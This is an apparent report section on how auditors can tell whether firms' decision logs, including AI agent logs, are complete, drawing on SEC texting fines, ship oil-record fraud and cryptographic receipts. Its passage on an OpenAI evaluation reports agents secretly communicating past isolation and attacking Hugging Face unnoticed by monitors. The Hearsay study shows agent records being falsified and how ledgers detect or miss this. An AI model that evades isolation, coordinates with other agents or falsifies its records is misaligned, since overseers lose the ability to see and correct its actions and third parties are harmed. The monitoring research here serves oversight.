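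A log can also contain pairs of entries that check each other. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, applies this to AI systems that refuse to generate harmful content. The system records each request before it evaluates it, and later records exactly one outcome, so that

`requests = refusals + generations + errors`

Kamimura's completeness invariant requires the number of requests to equal the total number of refusals, generations and errors. If a log has 1,000 requests, 40 refusals, 950 generations and 5 errors, then five requests have no outcome, and the auditor can ask what happened to them. But Kamimura concedes that the equation still balances if somebody removes a request together with its outcome, or if the system never logs either one. A checkpoint can expose the removal, but not a request that was never logged.

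### Penalties and suspicious patterns

Heavy penalties will lead some firms to log decisions they would otherwise have left out. A later OECD report, drawing on the experience of 21 countries, found a deterrent effect and rising compliance where tax authorities had introduced technology against sales suppression. This is good evidence that firms respond to the risk of being caught. But those authorities had changed how sales were recorded, so the report is weak evidence about the effect of penalties alone.

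A penalty for omitting decisions does not prove that a log is complete, because an operator could still leave some out and produce a log that looks the same as a complete one. The penalty also deters omission only if omissions can be detected. If the fine is €50 million and the chance of discovery is one in a thousand, the expected fine is only €50,000. A regulator who relies on fines still needs evidence from outside the log, or the chance of discovery will be close to zero.

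Suspicious patterns are more promising because they are at least visible in the log. If the bank's entries stop every Friday at four, or large loans disappear from the log in the month the approval rule begins, entries may be missing. But the pattern may have an innocent explanation, such as an office that closes early, so it doesn't justify the verdict "contradicted" on its own.

The absence of a suspicious pattern is even weaker evidence that a log is complete. The OECD's 2013 report describes a restaurant whose reported ratio of cash flow to sales was in line with national norms. When investigators added the hidden money, the ratio was far higher, so hiding income had made an unusually profitable restaurant look ordinary. The report also describes software that replaces expensive items on a bill with cheaper ones, which leaves no gap in the numbering, and software that adjusts stock records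 to match the deleted sales.

A bank's incomplete log could pass many statistical tests if the bank left out 2% of its loan decisions at random. The average loan, the share of refusals and the distribution over the week would stay about the same. The regulator could find the shortfall by comparing the log with the number of applications received, but only if somebody other than the bank had counted them.

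### If the firm also invents entries

So far the bank could leave out actions but not make them up. Real organisations may do both. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi et al., 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation described the change as positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Such a survey can show that falsification happens, but it can't reliably measure how often.

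Even without the premise, the auditor can't return "supported" from the bank's records alone. Dropping the premise adds possible worlds and removes none, so a sound rule has to be right in all the earlier cases and more, and the reason it couldn't return "supported" before still applies.

Returning "contradicted" does become harder if entries can be false. In state C of the email case, the gateway shows that tx-23 was delivered, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. An employee might have sent the email, and the team might have written the entry to blame the agent. Few firms forge evidence against themselves, and a regulator could reasonably treat the entry as an admission. But to prove that the agent sent the email, she would need an independent record of the sender.

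Inventing entries also makes omissions easier to hide. Suppose the gateway gives the auditor only the number of emails delivered, which is four. The firm can leave out the one that nobody approved, invent an entry for an approved one, and present a log with four entries. To catch this, the auditor would have to match log entries to deliveries by recipient and attachment, and look for any left unmatched on either side.

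Brandes reaches a similar conclusion about records of single decisions. Software can check that such a record has the right form, but no check on the record alone can determine whether it is true. A false record passed all the checks Brandes defined.

### Proof and reasonable confidence

A sound rule is never wrong, which is a far higher standard than regulators and auditors usually apply. The regulator may be content to know that the bank is probably not hiding much. Zhao and colleagues say that their verdicts are not assurance opinions, the conclusions that professional auditors issue. The verdicts do not cover sampling, the auditor's independence, or materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter).

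The log's contribution to that weaker conclusion depends on how a dishonest bank would behave. By Bayes' rule,

`odds of omission after reading the log = odds before × P(this log | omission) / P(this log | no omission)`

Penalties reduce the odds that a bank has omitted loans, before anyone reads the log. A test for suspicious patterns can show that a log is more likely to have come from one kind of bank than the other. But if a bank that omits loans is as likely to produce this log as an honest bank, reading it gives the regulator no reason to change those odds.

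Suppose a regulator believes that 20 of 100 banks leave loans out of their logs. She has a test that catches half of them and never flags an honest bank. 10 dishonest banks and 80 honest ones pass, so the chance that a passing bank is hiding loans is 1 in 9, down from 1 in 5 before the test. If the dishonest banks learn how the test works and adjust their logs, all 100 banks pass and the chance is 1 in 5 again. The regulator can't tell from the logs whether this has happened.

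Financial auditors have long dealt with evidence of this kind. Under an archived standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, they ask management to confirm in writing that there are no unrecorded transactions. According to an earlier version of the standard, auditors obtain such statements to complement their other procedures. When no outside record backs up the bank's log, it deserves about as much weight as one of these statements. It is the bank's own signed account of what its agent did, and it is detailed enough that a single outside record could prove it wrong.

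## How decisions have escaped official records

Activities at financial firms, shipping companies and a leading AI developer have taken place outside the records or controls meant to cover them. The cases differ widely in scale and motive, but the same questions apply to each: which record the rules required, where the activity actually took place, how someone found the gap, and what the penalty changed.

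### Business on personal phones

US financial firms have to archive their staff's business messages. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or for clients, to keep business messages, both sent and received, for at least three years. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires its members to keep the records that SEC and FINRA rules call for (Rule 4511) and to supervise their staff, which includes reviewing correspondence (Rule 3110). Investment advisers have a narrower duty that centres on messages about advice and recommendations.

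Firms archived company email and approved chat systems, but much of the conversation had moved to employees' own phones. The email archive wasn't connected to those phones, so the missing texts left no gap in it. Compliance Chief 360's *SEC Hits 10 More Financial Firms for Recordkeeping Violations* reports that the broker-dealers in one group of cases admitted their staff had texted about the firm's business since at least 2019. The firms had not preserved most of these messages, and some firms had probably deprived the SEC of evidence in other investigations. Supervisors and senior managers texted too, including some who were supposed to enforce the rule.

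The SEC found messages on unapproved channels by examining the communications of selected employees. The law firm Reed Smith reported that in many instances nearly all of those employees had used such channels at least sometimes. A copy of a text message can also survive on the recipient's phone after the sender has deleted it. Finextra's *SEC penalises 26 more firms over WhatsApp communications* quotes an SEC statement that several firms in the August 2024 group had reported themselves before any investigation began.

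The fines were large from the start. In December 2021 one broker-dealer agreed to pay $200 million to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. In September 2022 the same two agencies imposed more than $1.8 billion on over a dozen firms. Seward & Kissel (2023) give the SEC's own running count as of August 2023, and Mondaq, Seward & Kissel (2024), BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements* and PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges 12 Financial Firms for Recordkeeping Failures* cover four later rounds:

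| SEC announcement | Cases | SEC penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Total up to August 2023 | 30 actions | more than $1.5 billion |
| September 2023 | 10 firms | $79 million |
| February 2024 | 16 firms | about $81 million |
| August 2024 | 26 firms | more than $390 million |
| September 2024 | 12 firms | $88.2 million |

That adds up to more than 90 cases and more than $2.1 billion, without counting smaller SEC cases or the fines of other regulators.

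The firms that the SEC fined in February 2024 admitted the facts and agreed to hire independent consultants to review their procedures. The fines also gave firms a reason to report themselves. In August 2024, penalties ran up to $50 million per firm, while the three firms that received large reductions for reporting themselves paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million. It is unclear whether employees texted less. The SEC kept finding the same behaviour for years after the first big fine, but many of the messages were older than the fines, so this doesn't prove that the fines failed.

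The SEC's priorities then changed. Paul Atkins became its chairman in April 2025 and has pursued what Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era*, calls a "back to basics" agenda. In its results for the fiscal year that ended in September, the SEC (2026) said it concentrates on fraud, market manipulation, insider trading, misconduct by gatekeepers and misleading financial reporting. It did not list missing text messages. Its civil penalties for all cases that year totaled $343 million, less than the 26 firms penalized in August 2024 paid for their messages alone. FINRA seems to have moved less. Sullivan (2026) titled an article *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, and Wingfield also warns brokers not to conclude that regulators have stopped caring. Still, a firm that weighs the cost of archiving texts against the expected fine would have less financial reason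 to archive them in 2026 than in 2024.

### Oily waste and the oil record book

Water and leaking oil collect at the bottom of a ship's engine room. International rules allow the crew to pump this bilge water into the sea only after a machine called an oily water separator has reduced the oil to 15 parts per million. On large ships, a sensor called the oil content monitor sounds an alarm and stops the discharge if it detects more than that in the outflow.

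The crew must enter each of these operations in an oil record book. According to INTERPOL's manual for investigators, the book covers transfers of oil between tanks, incineration, disposal ashore and every discharge through the separator. The officer in charge signs each operation, the master signs each page, and the ship keeps the book for three years after the last entry. Hammond's *Oil Record Book Violation Cases* adds that the crew must also record accidental and exceptional discharges and the reasons for them. This scope is much clearer than "every consequential decision", because an engineer who pumps bilge water overboard can't reasonably doubt that the discharge must be recorded.

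Some ship engineers illegally pump oily waste overboard through a bypass that sailors call a magic pipe, and either leave it out of the official record or enter it as a lawful discharge. The best-documented case is the cruise ship Caribbean Princess. Its operator, Princess Cruise Lines, admitted that the ship had made illegal discharges since 2005, a year after it entered service (U.S. Department of Justice, *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution*). In August 2013 its engineers released about 4,227 gallons of oily waste 23 miles off the English coast. At the same time, they ran clean seawater through the ship's separator to create a digital record of a lawful discharge that accounted for the missing waste.

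Nobody had to edit that record, because the equipment correctly measured the water sent through it. The engineers had arranged for that water not to be the waste the equipment was meant to monitor. They had also kept the quantities in balance, so an inspector who compared the volume of waste with the volume discharged might have found nothing wrong.

A newly hired engineer exposed the gap by photographing the pipe and reporting it to the British authorities when the ship reached Southampton. His superiors had the pipe removed and told the crew to lie. Inspectors boarded the ship in England and again in New York, and some of the crew lied both times. But the investigators had photographs of the pipe in place and of the same spot after its removal. In March 2014 they boarded again in Houston and found another unauthorised valve that crew members had described. When the company removed it, there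 was black oil inside, which would not have been there if the valve had carried only clean water.

Physical evidence can contradict a ship's oil record book. Schuler (2026), in *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges*, reports a conviction over the container ship MSC Samira III. Between June and September 2024, its crew used portable pumps and hoses to move bilge water into the sewage tank, then emptied it into the sea. From September until January 2025, they ran fresh water past the oil content monitor while discharging the oily water overboard. In a similar case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $2M for Maritime Pollution Offense* (2025) reports that a manager of the tanker Swift Winchester found what looked like oil in its sewage tank, where lawful treatment would not have put any. A crew member later gave the US Coast Guard photographs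 and video of the discharges.

Equipment can also be evidence, so crews hide it. On the tanker Kriti Ruby, the crew put most of the pumps and hoses in a sealed empty space inside the ship, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator and Owner of Oil Tanker Plead Guilty and Are Sentenced*.

Quantities can also reveal missing entries. INTERPOL's rule of thumb is that 1–2% of the heavy fuel a ship burns ends up as sludge, so a ship that has burned 2,000 tonnes should have produced 20 to 40 tonnes. If the tanks hold 5 tonnes and the book and port receipts account for another 5, at least 10 tonnes are missing. Fuel quality can shift the range, so the gap is a reason to search the ship but isn't proof. Bilge water is harder to predict because it depends on leaks, condensation and cleaning, but investigators can use the crew's own tank measurements, which Hammond mentions among the documents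 in such cases. If a tank's contents fell by 8 cubic metres overnight and the book records no transfer or discharge, the book is incomplete.

Inspections still miss a lot. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case* describes two visits by the Samira III to Philadelphia in January 2025. On the first, inspectors detained the ship for three days because of oil in the engine room, a faulty emergency generator and poor maintenance. The illegal discharges came to light only when it returned less than three weeks later. In another case, a routine Coast Guard inspection did find a portable pump and hose on a bulk carrier. The U.S. Department of Justice prosecuted the ship's companies in New Orleans, and a court fined them $1.85 million and banned them from operating in the United States.

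The false book also gives prosecutors a violation within US jurisdiction. Hammond explains that the United States can enforce the record-keeping rules against a foreign ship only for violations in US waters or ports, and the crew may have dumped the oil far outside them. But when an officer hands the book to an inspector in a US port, the ship is presenting an inaccurate record there. A bank regulator could use the same approach. It may have no power over a loan that the bank's foreign subsidiary made with an undeclared model, but it can punish the bank for submitting a log that wrongly omits the loan.

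### What the fines changed on the ships

Princess paid $40 million for illegal dumping, and the judge awarded $1 million to the engineer. The company upgraded the separators and monitors across its fleet. The sentence also put its sister companies' ships that traded in the US under five years of outside audits and a court-appointed monitor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*.

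Two years later the company was back in court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty* (2019) reports that Princess and its parent, Carnival, had secretly sent teams to ships before independent inspections, partly so that the inspectors would find fewer problems. The judge told them to stop in December 2017, but they started a second secret programme soon afterwards. Staff had also falsified training records on two ships, and one ship had dumped plastic in Bahamian waters without recording it accurately. Carnival and Princess paid another $20 million and had to fund 15 more audits a year, in addition to about 37.

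In 2022 Princess admitted a further violation. The company had not let its internal investigators decide what their investigations would cover, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*. The court's monitor and the outside auditor blamed a culture that avoided bad news. As part of the settlement, Carnival had to let the investigators start inquiries themselves and report directly to a committee of its board.

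The first penalty changed the equipment and brought in outsiders, but it also gave the company a reason to manage what those outsiders saw. These documents don't reliably show whether the ships dumped less oil, but they do show that the auditors and the monitor found violations for years, which is more than the company's own management had done between 2005 and 2013.

Replacing the person responsible may not make the records accurate. On the Swift Winchester, the company dismissed the chief engineer after its manager found what appeared to be oil. The new chief engineer had the crew clean an oily filter on deck, and the waste washed into the sea. The ship still entered two US ports with a record book that the crew knew to be false.

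### Unapproved AI tools at work

Staff can bypass official systems with AI tools as easily as they did with phones, and often no rule requires them to keep a record. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and colleagues, is one of the larger surveys of AI use. Published by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, it covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and more than half admitted to hiding their use of it. KPMG sells advice on AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the report describes its sampling and questions.

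The prompts and answers usually stay in an employee's private account with an outside company, where the employer can't see them. The researchers learned of the practice through a survey, which led to no penalties because it was meant to measure behaviour rather than accuse particular firms.

This survey is decent evidence that many people use AI outside official systems, but very weak evidence about consequential decisions. Suppose a bank has 1,000 employees and half of them break its AI policy. The survey result would be the same whether all 500 were polishing emails or 20 of them were scoring loan applicants with a private chatbot. Because the survey counts people rather than decisions, a branch manager who scores many applicants with a private tool counts the same as a colleague who uses AI to fix grammar.

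Policy violations are also an imperfect measure of unlogged decisions. An employee who pastes customer data into an approved tool breaks the policy but leaves a record, while one who follows a chatbot's advice at a firm with no AI policy leaves no record without breaking any rule. People tend to under-report behaviour they could be punished for. The answers are almost two years old, and the use of AI has grown quickly, so the percentages may be out of date.

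A more useful survey would ask staff about particular decisions, for example whether an AI tool influenced the last loan application they handled, which tool, and whether the file mentions it. The results could then at least be reported as a share of decisions.

### Agents in an OpenAI evaluation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its researchers. The company learned that its own agents were responsible only about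 a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and an internal tool had raised an alarm. OpenAI has since said that it monitors its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely and isolates models under test more strictly.

### Convenience and concealment

In the finance and shipping cases, the official record covered one channel and the activity went through another that was quicker or cheaper. Evidence from outside the record exposed the gap, such as an employee's phone, oil in a valve, or an insider's report. The second channel was usually something ordinary that every banker or ship already had, such as a phone or a sewage tank.

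What a regulator should do depends heavily on people's motives. Most of the bankers were probably texting because clients and colleagues texted them. Behaviour like that spreads widely and tends to leave evidence, so checking a sample of phones is likely to find it. A better official channel should also make it less common. If the bank's lending system takes ten minutes to open and a chatbot takes ten seconds, staff will use the chatbot, and the bank could reduce the problem by connecting an equally quick tool to the log.

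A more convenient record book would not have stopped the dumping from the Caribbean Princess, whose chief engineer told his subordinates that unloading the waste in port cost too much. People who conceal what they do also invent entries, hide equipment and rehearse what to tell inspectors. A regulator needs more than one kind of independent evidence to catch them, because they may anticipate any single check, as the ship's engineers did when they ran seawater through the separator.

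People who keep decisions off the record for convenience can later have a reason to conceal them. An employee who started texting because it was easy has a reason to delete the messages once the first big fine is in the news. The bank's loan officers might start using an unapproved model because it is fast, and hide it only when the regulator asks for the log. Announcing an inspection long in advance may therefore lead people to conceal decisions they had only carelessly failed to record.

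Software acts faster than a ship's crew, and fewer people know what it is doing. The Caribbean Princess bypassed its equipment for eight years before anyone was caught, but the main part of the OpenAI incident took less than a week, so a yearly audit of agents would come far too late. Several engineers have to fit a magic pipe, run it and keep quiet, and any of them can photograph it. When agents act through an unwatched channel, there may be no human witness, and discovery depends on monitoring or on the people harmed. Even after discovery, the account may be incomplete. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but still reported that its data had missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

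### Only discovered cases can be counted

The examples above all come from gaps that somebody found or admitted to, so it is risky to infer from them how common off-log decisions are or how they usually come to light.

Suppose that 200 ships dump oil illegally. The crews of 40 ships carelessly leave hoses lying about, and inspectors catch half of these ships (20). The crews of the other 160 clean up well, and inspectors catch only 5% of them (8). Careless crews therefore account for 71% of the 28 ships in the court records, but only 20% of all the ships that dumped oil. Someone who studied only the court records would conclude that offenders are usually sloppy and that inspections work well, even though inspectors missed 172 of the 200 ships.

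The real cases probably have the same bias. Many involve an informant. For example, the investigation of the bulk carrier Gannet Bulker began with a crew member's message on social media, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty to Dumping Oily Waste*. A crew in which nobody talks is much less likely to end up in court, so these cases don't show that somebody usually talks. Similarly, inspectors grasped the scale of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme only after the country had lost a war.

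Counts of cases also depend on how hard anyone looks for them. A fall in the number of SEC fines after 2024 could mean that bankers now use the archived systems, or that the SEC has stopped examining their phones.

The SEC's samples are more informative than its totals because they include the number of employees examined. If investigators examine 30 employees at a firm and find that 28 have used unapproved channels, they can infer something about the firm's other employees, including those whose messages nobody has read. They can infer less about other firms, because the SEC chose which firms to investigate, and less still if it picked employees it already suspected. To learn how common the practice is across banks, a regulator would have to choose both banks and employees at random, including banks it had no reason to suspect.

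## Checking the log against a record someone else keeps

Evidence from outside the firms' own records exposed the bankers' texts and the ships' magic pipes. A regulator can look for such evidence routinely by comparing a firm's log with a record of the same events that somebody else keeps, which accountants call reconciliation. This can reveal decisions missing from the log. Zhao and colleagues proved that nobody can rule out such omissions using only the firm's own records.

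### Matching in both directions

The bank says its log has an entry for every loan above €10,000 that it paid out in March. It sends most loans through a payment operator, a company that moves money between banks and keeps its own record of each transfer. The regulator first decides what counts as a match, for example the same account and amount, with dates no more than three days apart. A loan number in both the log entry and the payment reference would work better, because fees can change the amount and customers can change accounts.

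She then pairs each transfer with one log entry, and uses each entry only once. Otherwise one approved loan of €20,000 could account for two payments of €20,000 to the same person. Finally she lists the transfers that have no entry, and the entries that have no transfer:

| Applicant | Payment operator's record | Bank's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €20,000 | €20,000 | match |
| E | €80,000 | nothing | missing from the log |
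| J | €35,000 | €53,000 | amounts differ |
| K | nothing | €25,000 | missing from the operator's record |

The payment to E may be a loan the bank never logged, a loan it logged in April, or a refund. If somebody typed the wrong account number into the log, the payment and its log entry would both be unmatched, so the regulator should compare the unmatched payments with the unmatched entries before she accuses the bank.

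The entry for K could describe an approved loan that K decided not to take. K might also have an account at the bank itself, in which case the money never passed through the operator. The operator may have lost a record, or the bank may have invented the loan. The difference for J could come from two swapped digits or a deliberate change.

Even the match for A shows only that the money left the bank, since the operator doesn't know whether officer Ruiz reviewed the loan. If the bank pays an unlogged loan into an account on its own books, the loan appears in neither record. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many such loans there are from the overlap between several incomplete records, but reconciliation can't identify them.

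### A test on AI agents

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested reconciliation on AI agents that write software. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. The harness usually also writes the record of the run.

The researchers first examined sixteen open-source agent frameworks, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the framework itself wrote. A language model made these judgments, citing the file and line for each as required. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. Human reviewers checked other properties but not this one, so the result depends on two models' reading of the code.

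The researchers then added a hash chain to the record of aider, one of the sixteen, and made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a claim the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Perhaps a careful reader would notice. To find out, the researchers made a copy of each of 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in it. They refined these changes until a language model that saw both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one better than chance. Other readers then judged each version separately:

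| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

In 74% to 91% of runs, the models understood the records well enough to name the software fault the agent was working on. But Gemini suspected a large share of the original records as well as most of the altered ones. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 unaltered ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 unaltered ones.

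### The ledger outside the harness

A harness has to contact the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues recorded both. A proxy, a program that all messages between the harness and the model had to pass through, logged each request and reply. A second monitor logged every process the agent started and every file it changed. Both wrote to a ledger that the harness did not control.

One check listed whatever appeared only in the ledger, and a reverse check listed whatever appeared only in the agent's record. Together they detected the falsehood in all 28 of aider's runs.

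In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed all the matching rules before they ran anything. They recorded 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5 and altered copies of the records. The checks reported 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. It flagged every record that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task, so it wasn't simply too lenient.

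In an earlier test on 115 altered records from five harnesses, the checks caught 109 of the alterations. The rules need exemptions because some harnesses legitimately write text that never reaches the model, such as the output of the last command in a run. With the exemptions named in advance, the reverse check wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. It flagged only 1 after the researchers had looked at these records and extended the exemptions, so an auditor who meets an unfamiliar log format should expect many false alarms at first. The extended rules later flagged none of 56 new unaltered records from two of the harnesses.

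The first check also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool request per turn. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single request, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also drops requests that contain an option it doesn't recognise. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of 412 tool requests were missing from its records, spread over 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of them, so a log of actions taken would have lost little, but a log presented as a complete record of what the AI proposed would have been missing 9% of the requests.

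### What could get round the ledger

The ledger works only if the harness has no other way to reach the model. Dai and colleagues enforced this in the 84 runs by blocking every network connection except the one through the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. A firm would have to confine its agents in the same way. Even then, an undeclared agent on another machine would not appear in either the log or the ledger.

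The researchers also had to trust whoever ran the ledger. To check it, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each was identical to the copy in the ledger. For two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The researchers retrieved each copy by its call's identifier, so the matches show that the calls in the ledger were genuine, but not that the ledger contained every call. A regulator would care more about whether any calls were missing, and checking that would require the provider to list every call from the firm's accounts.

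A harness can also send the model false information. In 11 runs, the researchers' modified harness reported to the model that a failed test had passed, so the proxy logged the false result. The monitor on the computer detected this every time, because the test process had ended with an error code.

Finally, another model, given the rules and the ledger, tried to add one false item to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated genuine text, which the original check accepted because it was in the ledger. The fix lets each item in the ledger account for only one item in the record, much like the regulator's rule for loans. After a small repair, this version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

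These are strong results for a narrow setting. The study used fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, while a bank's agents may run for days and pass work between several firms. The method adds little overhead, however. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, and the proxy typically delayed a call by about a millisecond.

### Who should keep the second record

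| Keeper | What its record can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model or cloud provider | Requests from the firm's account, and the replies | What the firm did with a reply; models that run elsewhere |
| Payment operator or another bank | Money that left the firm | Refusals, advice, and transfers within the firm |
| Mail gateway | Emails that left the firm | Phone calls, private accounts, and often who or what wrote the email |
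| Recipient of an action | The request it received and its own response | Requests that went to somebody else |
| Person the decision affects | The decision and when it arrived | Other people's decisions, and whether a human reviewed hers |

Whether a record keeper is independent depends on who is under suspicion. A bank's records can be used to check a shop, which can't rewrite them, but they are weak evidence about the bank's own loans because the bank can. If a firm's IT department runs the mail gateway, the gateway's records can be used to check the team in charge of the agent, but not managers who control both the team and the IT department. A model provider is a separate company, but it may not want to embarrass a large customer.

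The payment operator is probably the best source of outside records for the bank's loans, because it records the transfer of money regardless of who decided on the loan. It also serves many banks and would risk a lot by falsifying transfers for one of them. A refused loan produces no transfer, so the regulator has to rely on the applicants to check refusals.

### Receipts signed by recipients

The service that receives an agent's request can also sign a receipt for it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol for this called Sello. The agent presents an access token, a signed digital pass that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out the request or refuses it, then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and adds it to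 a public Merkle log. The owner later searches the log for receipts that carry the hash of the token. An agent can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's signing key. In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about half a millisecond.

If the agent has twenty receipts and the log's operator returns only ten, the inclusion proofs for those ten still verify, because none of them depends on how many other receipts match the search. The operator may be hiding the other ten, its search index may have missed them, or they may be in a different log.

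Figuera proposes three remedies. The log's operator can sign a statement that the results of a query include every matching receipt up to a given log size. The owner can download the whole log and search it herself. Services can also send each receipt to several independent logs, so that one dishonest operator can't hide it. Downloading the whole log is the most reliable remedy against a dishonest operator, but it also takes the most resources.

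Even the complete log contains only the receipts that services submitted. An agent that calls no service produces no receipt, and a service that colludes with the firm can issue a false one or none. Sello also protects the owner from the agent and whoever runs it, but a regulator may suspect the owner. If the bank is the owner, it holds the decryption key and could give its agent a second token that the regulator doesn't know about. Figuera suggests also encrypting receipts to a regulator's key. The regulator could then read them without the bank's help, but would still have to find out about the second token.

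According to Figuera, no service issues these receipts yet because none has a reason to. A law could require them, or payment systems could pay only services that issue them. The payment requirement could spread faster because services already want to get paid.

### Parties that log each other's messages

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system in which both sides of an exchange hold evidence about each other's logs. Applied to a payment order from the bank to the operator, it would work like this:

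1. The bank's computer logs the order and sends it with a signed hash of the bank's log at that point.
2. The operator's computer checks the signature, logs the order, and returns an acknowledgment with a signed hash of its own log.
3. Each side now has proof that the other logged the order. If the bank later presents a log without it, the hash the bank signed won't match.

If no acknowledgment arrives, the bank complains to the operator's witnesses, which are other computers that monitor the operator. Witnesses also collect the signed hashes to check that each computer keeps only one log. They then rerun each computer's software on the logged inputs to see whether it gives the same outputs. Rerunning is difficult with language models, which often give different answers to the same question, but Haeberlen and colleagues note that other checks can replace it, such as comparing the log with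 a written rule.

The guarantee covers only messages to or from an honest party. If the bank and a broker agree to keep a deal quiet, both can leave it out of their logs, and no honest computer has the missing half. PeerReview also needs at least one honest computer among each computer and its witnesses. If a fraction φ of N computers is dishonest and each computer has ψ randomly chosen witnesses, then

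`P(at least one computer has only dishonest witnesses) = 1 − (1 − φ^ψ)^N`

With 1,000 computers, 10% of them dishonest, five witnesses per computer are enough to keep this probability just below 1%. But the formula assumes that the dishonest computers are scattered at random. Banks that compete in the same market may all want to hide the same thing, and a bank that can choose its own witnesses will choose friendly ones. Witnesses may also skip the work, since it mostly benefits others. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem of selfish participants.

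### People who check their own entries

Cryptocurrency exchanges hold money for their customers, and an exchange that is short of funds has a reason to understate how much it owes. In a proof of liabilities, the exchange commits to a list of all its customers' balances, and each customer checks that hers is on it. One design uses a Merkle tree in which every node also stores the sum of the balances below it. If four customers hold 5, 3, 7 and 2 coins, the two middle nodes store 8 and 9, and the root stores 17. An exchange that leaves out the third customer can publish a total of 10, but it can't give her a valid proof that her 7 coins are in the tree.

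*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) lists Binance, OKX and Gate.io among the exchanges that offer such checks, and Kraken provides an open-source tool for its customers. A bank could similarly let each loan applicant check that the log contains her application and its outcome.

If the exchange omits k customers, and each of them checks with probability p independently of the others, the chance that nobody checks is (1 − p)^k. The probability of detection is therefore

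`P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, calculate the chance of catching an exchange that omits 100 of its 10 million customers. If 0.01% of customers check, the chance is about 1%. At 0.1% it is 9.5%, and at 5% it is 99.4%. These rates are assumed, not measured, but they show why making the check easier could help more than strengthening its cryptography. By the same calculation, if 1% of loan applicants check, a bank that hides 500 decisions has a 99.3% chance of being caught, while one that hides 10 has a 9.6% chance, even though 10 large loans may matter much more than 500 small ones.

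Earlier work had suggested that checks by 0.05% of customers could be enough. Mohamed and Karame object that this assumes customers check at random. An exchange may be able to predict who checks and omit the others. It can also make a deal with a customer, who lets it record her balance as zero in return for being first in line to withdraw her money. She takes no risk, because if the exchange breaks the deal, she can still check, complain, and pose as a victim.

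Loans have the same problem. Applicant E got €80,000 without a review and has little reason to complain that the loan is missing from the log. Applicants the bank refused are much more likely to check. Letting applicants check their own entries is therefore better at catching missing refusals than missing favours.

Mohamed and Karame propose that customers sign every change to their balance, so that auditors can reject any unsigned change. The customer in the secret deal would then have to actually sign away her balance. Signatures protect existing entries, but the exchange can still ignore a request for a new one, so customers have to check once after each request. An unlogged loan is a missing new entry, so signatures would not reveal it unless E checked.

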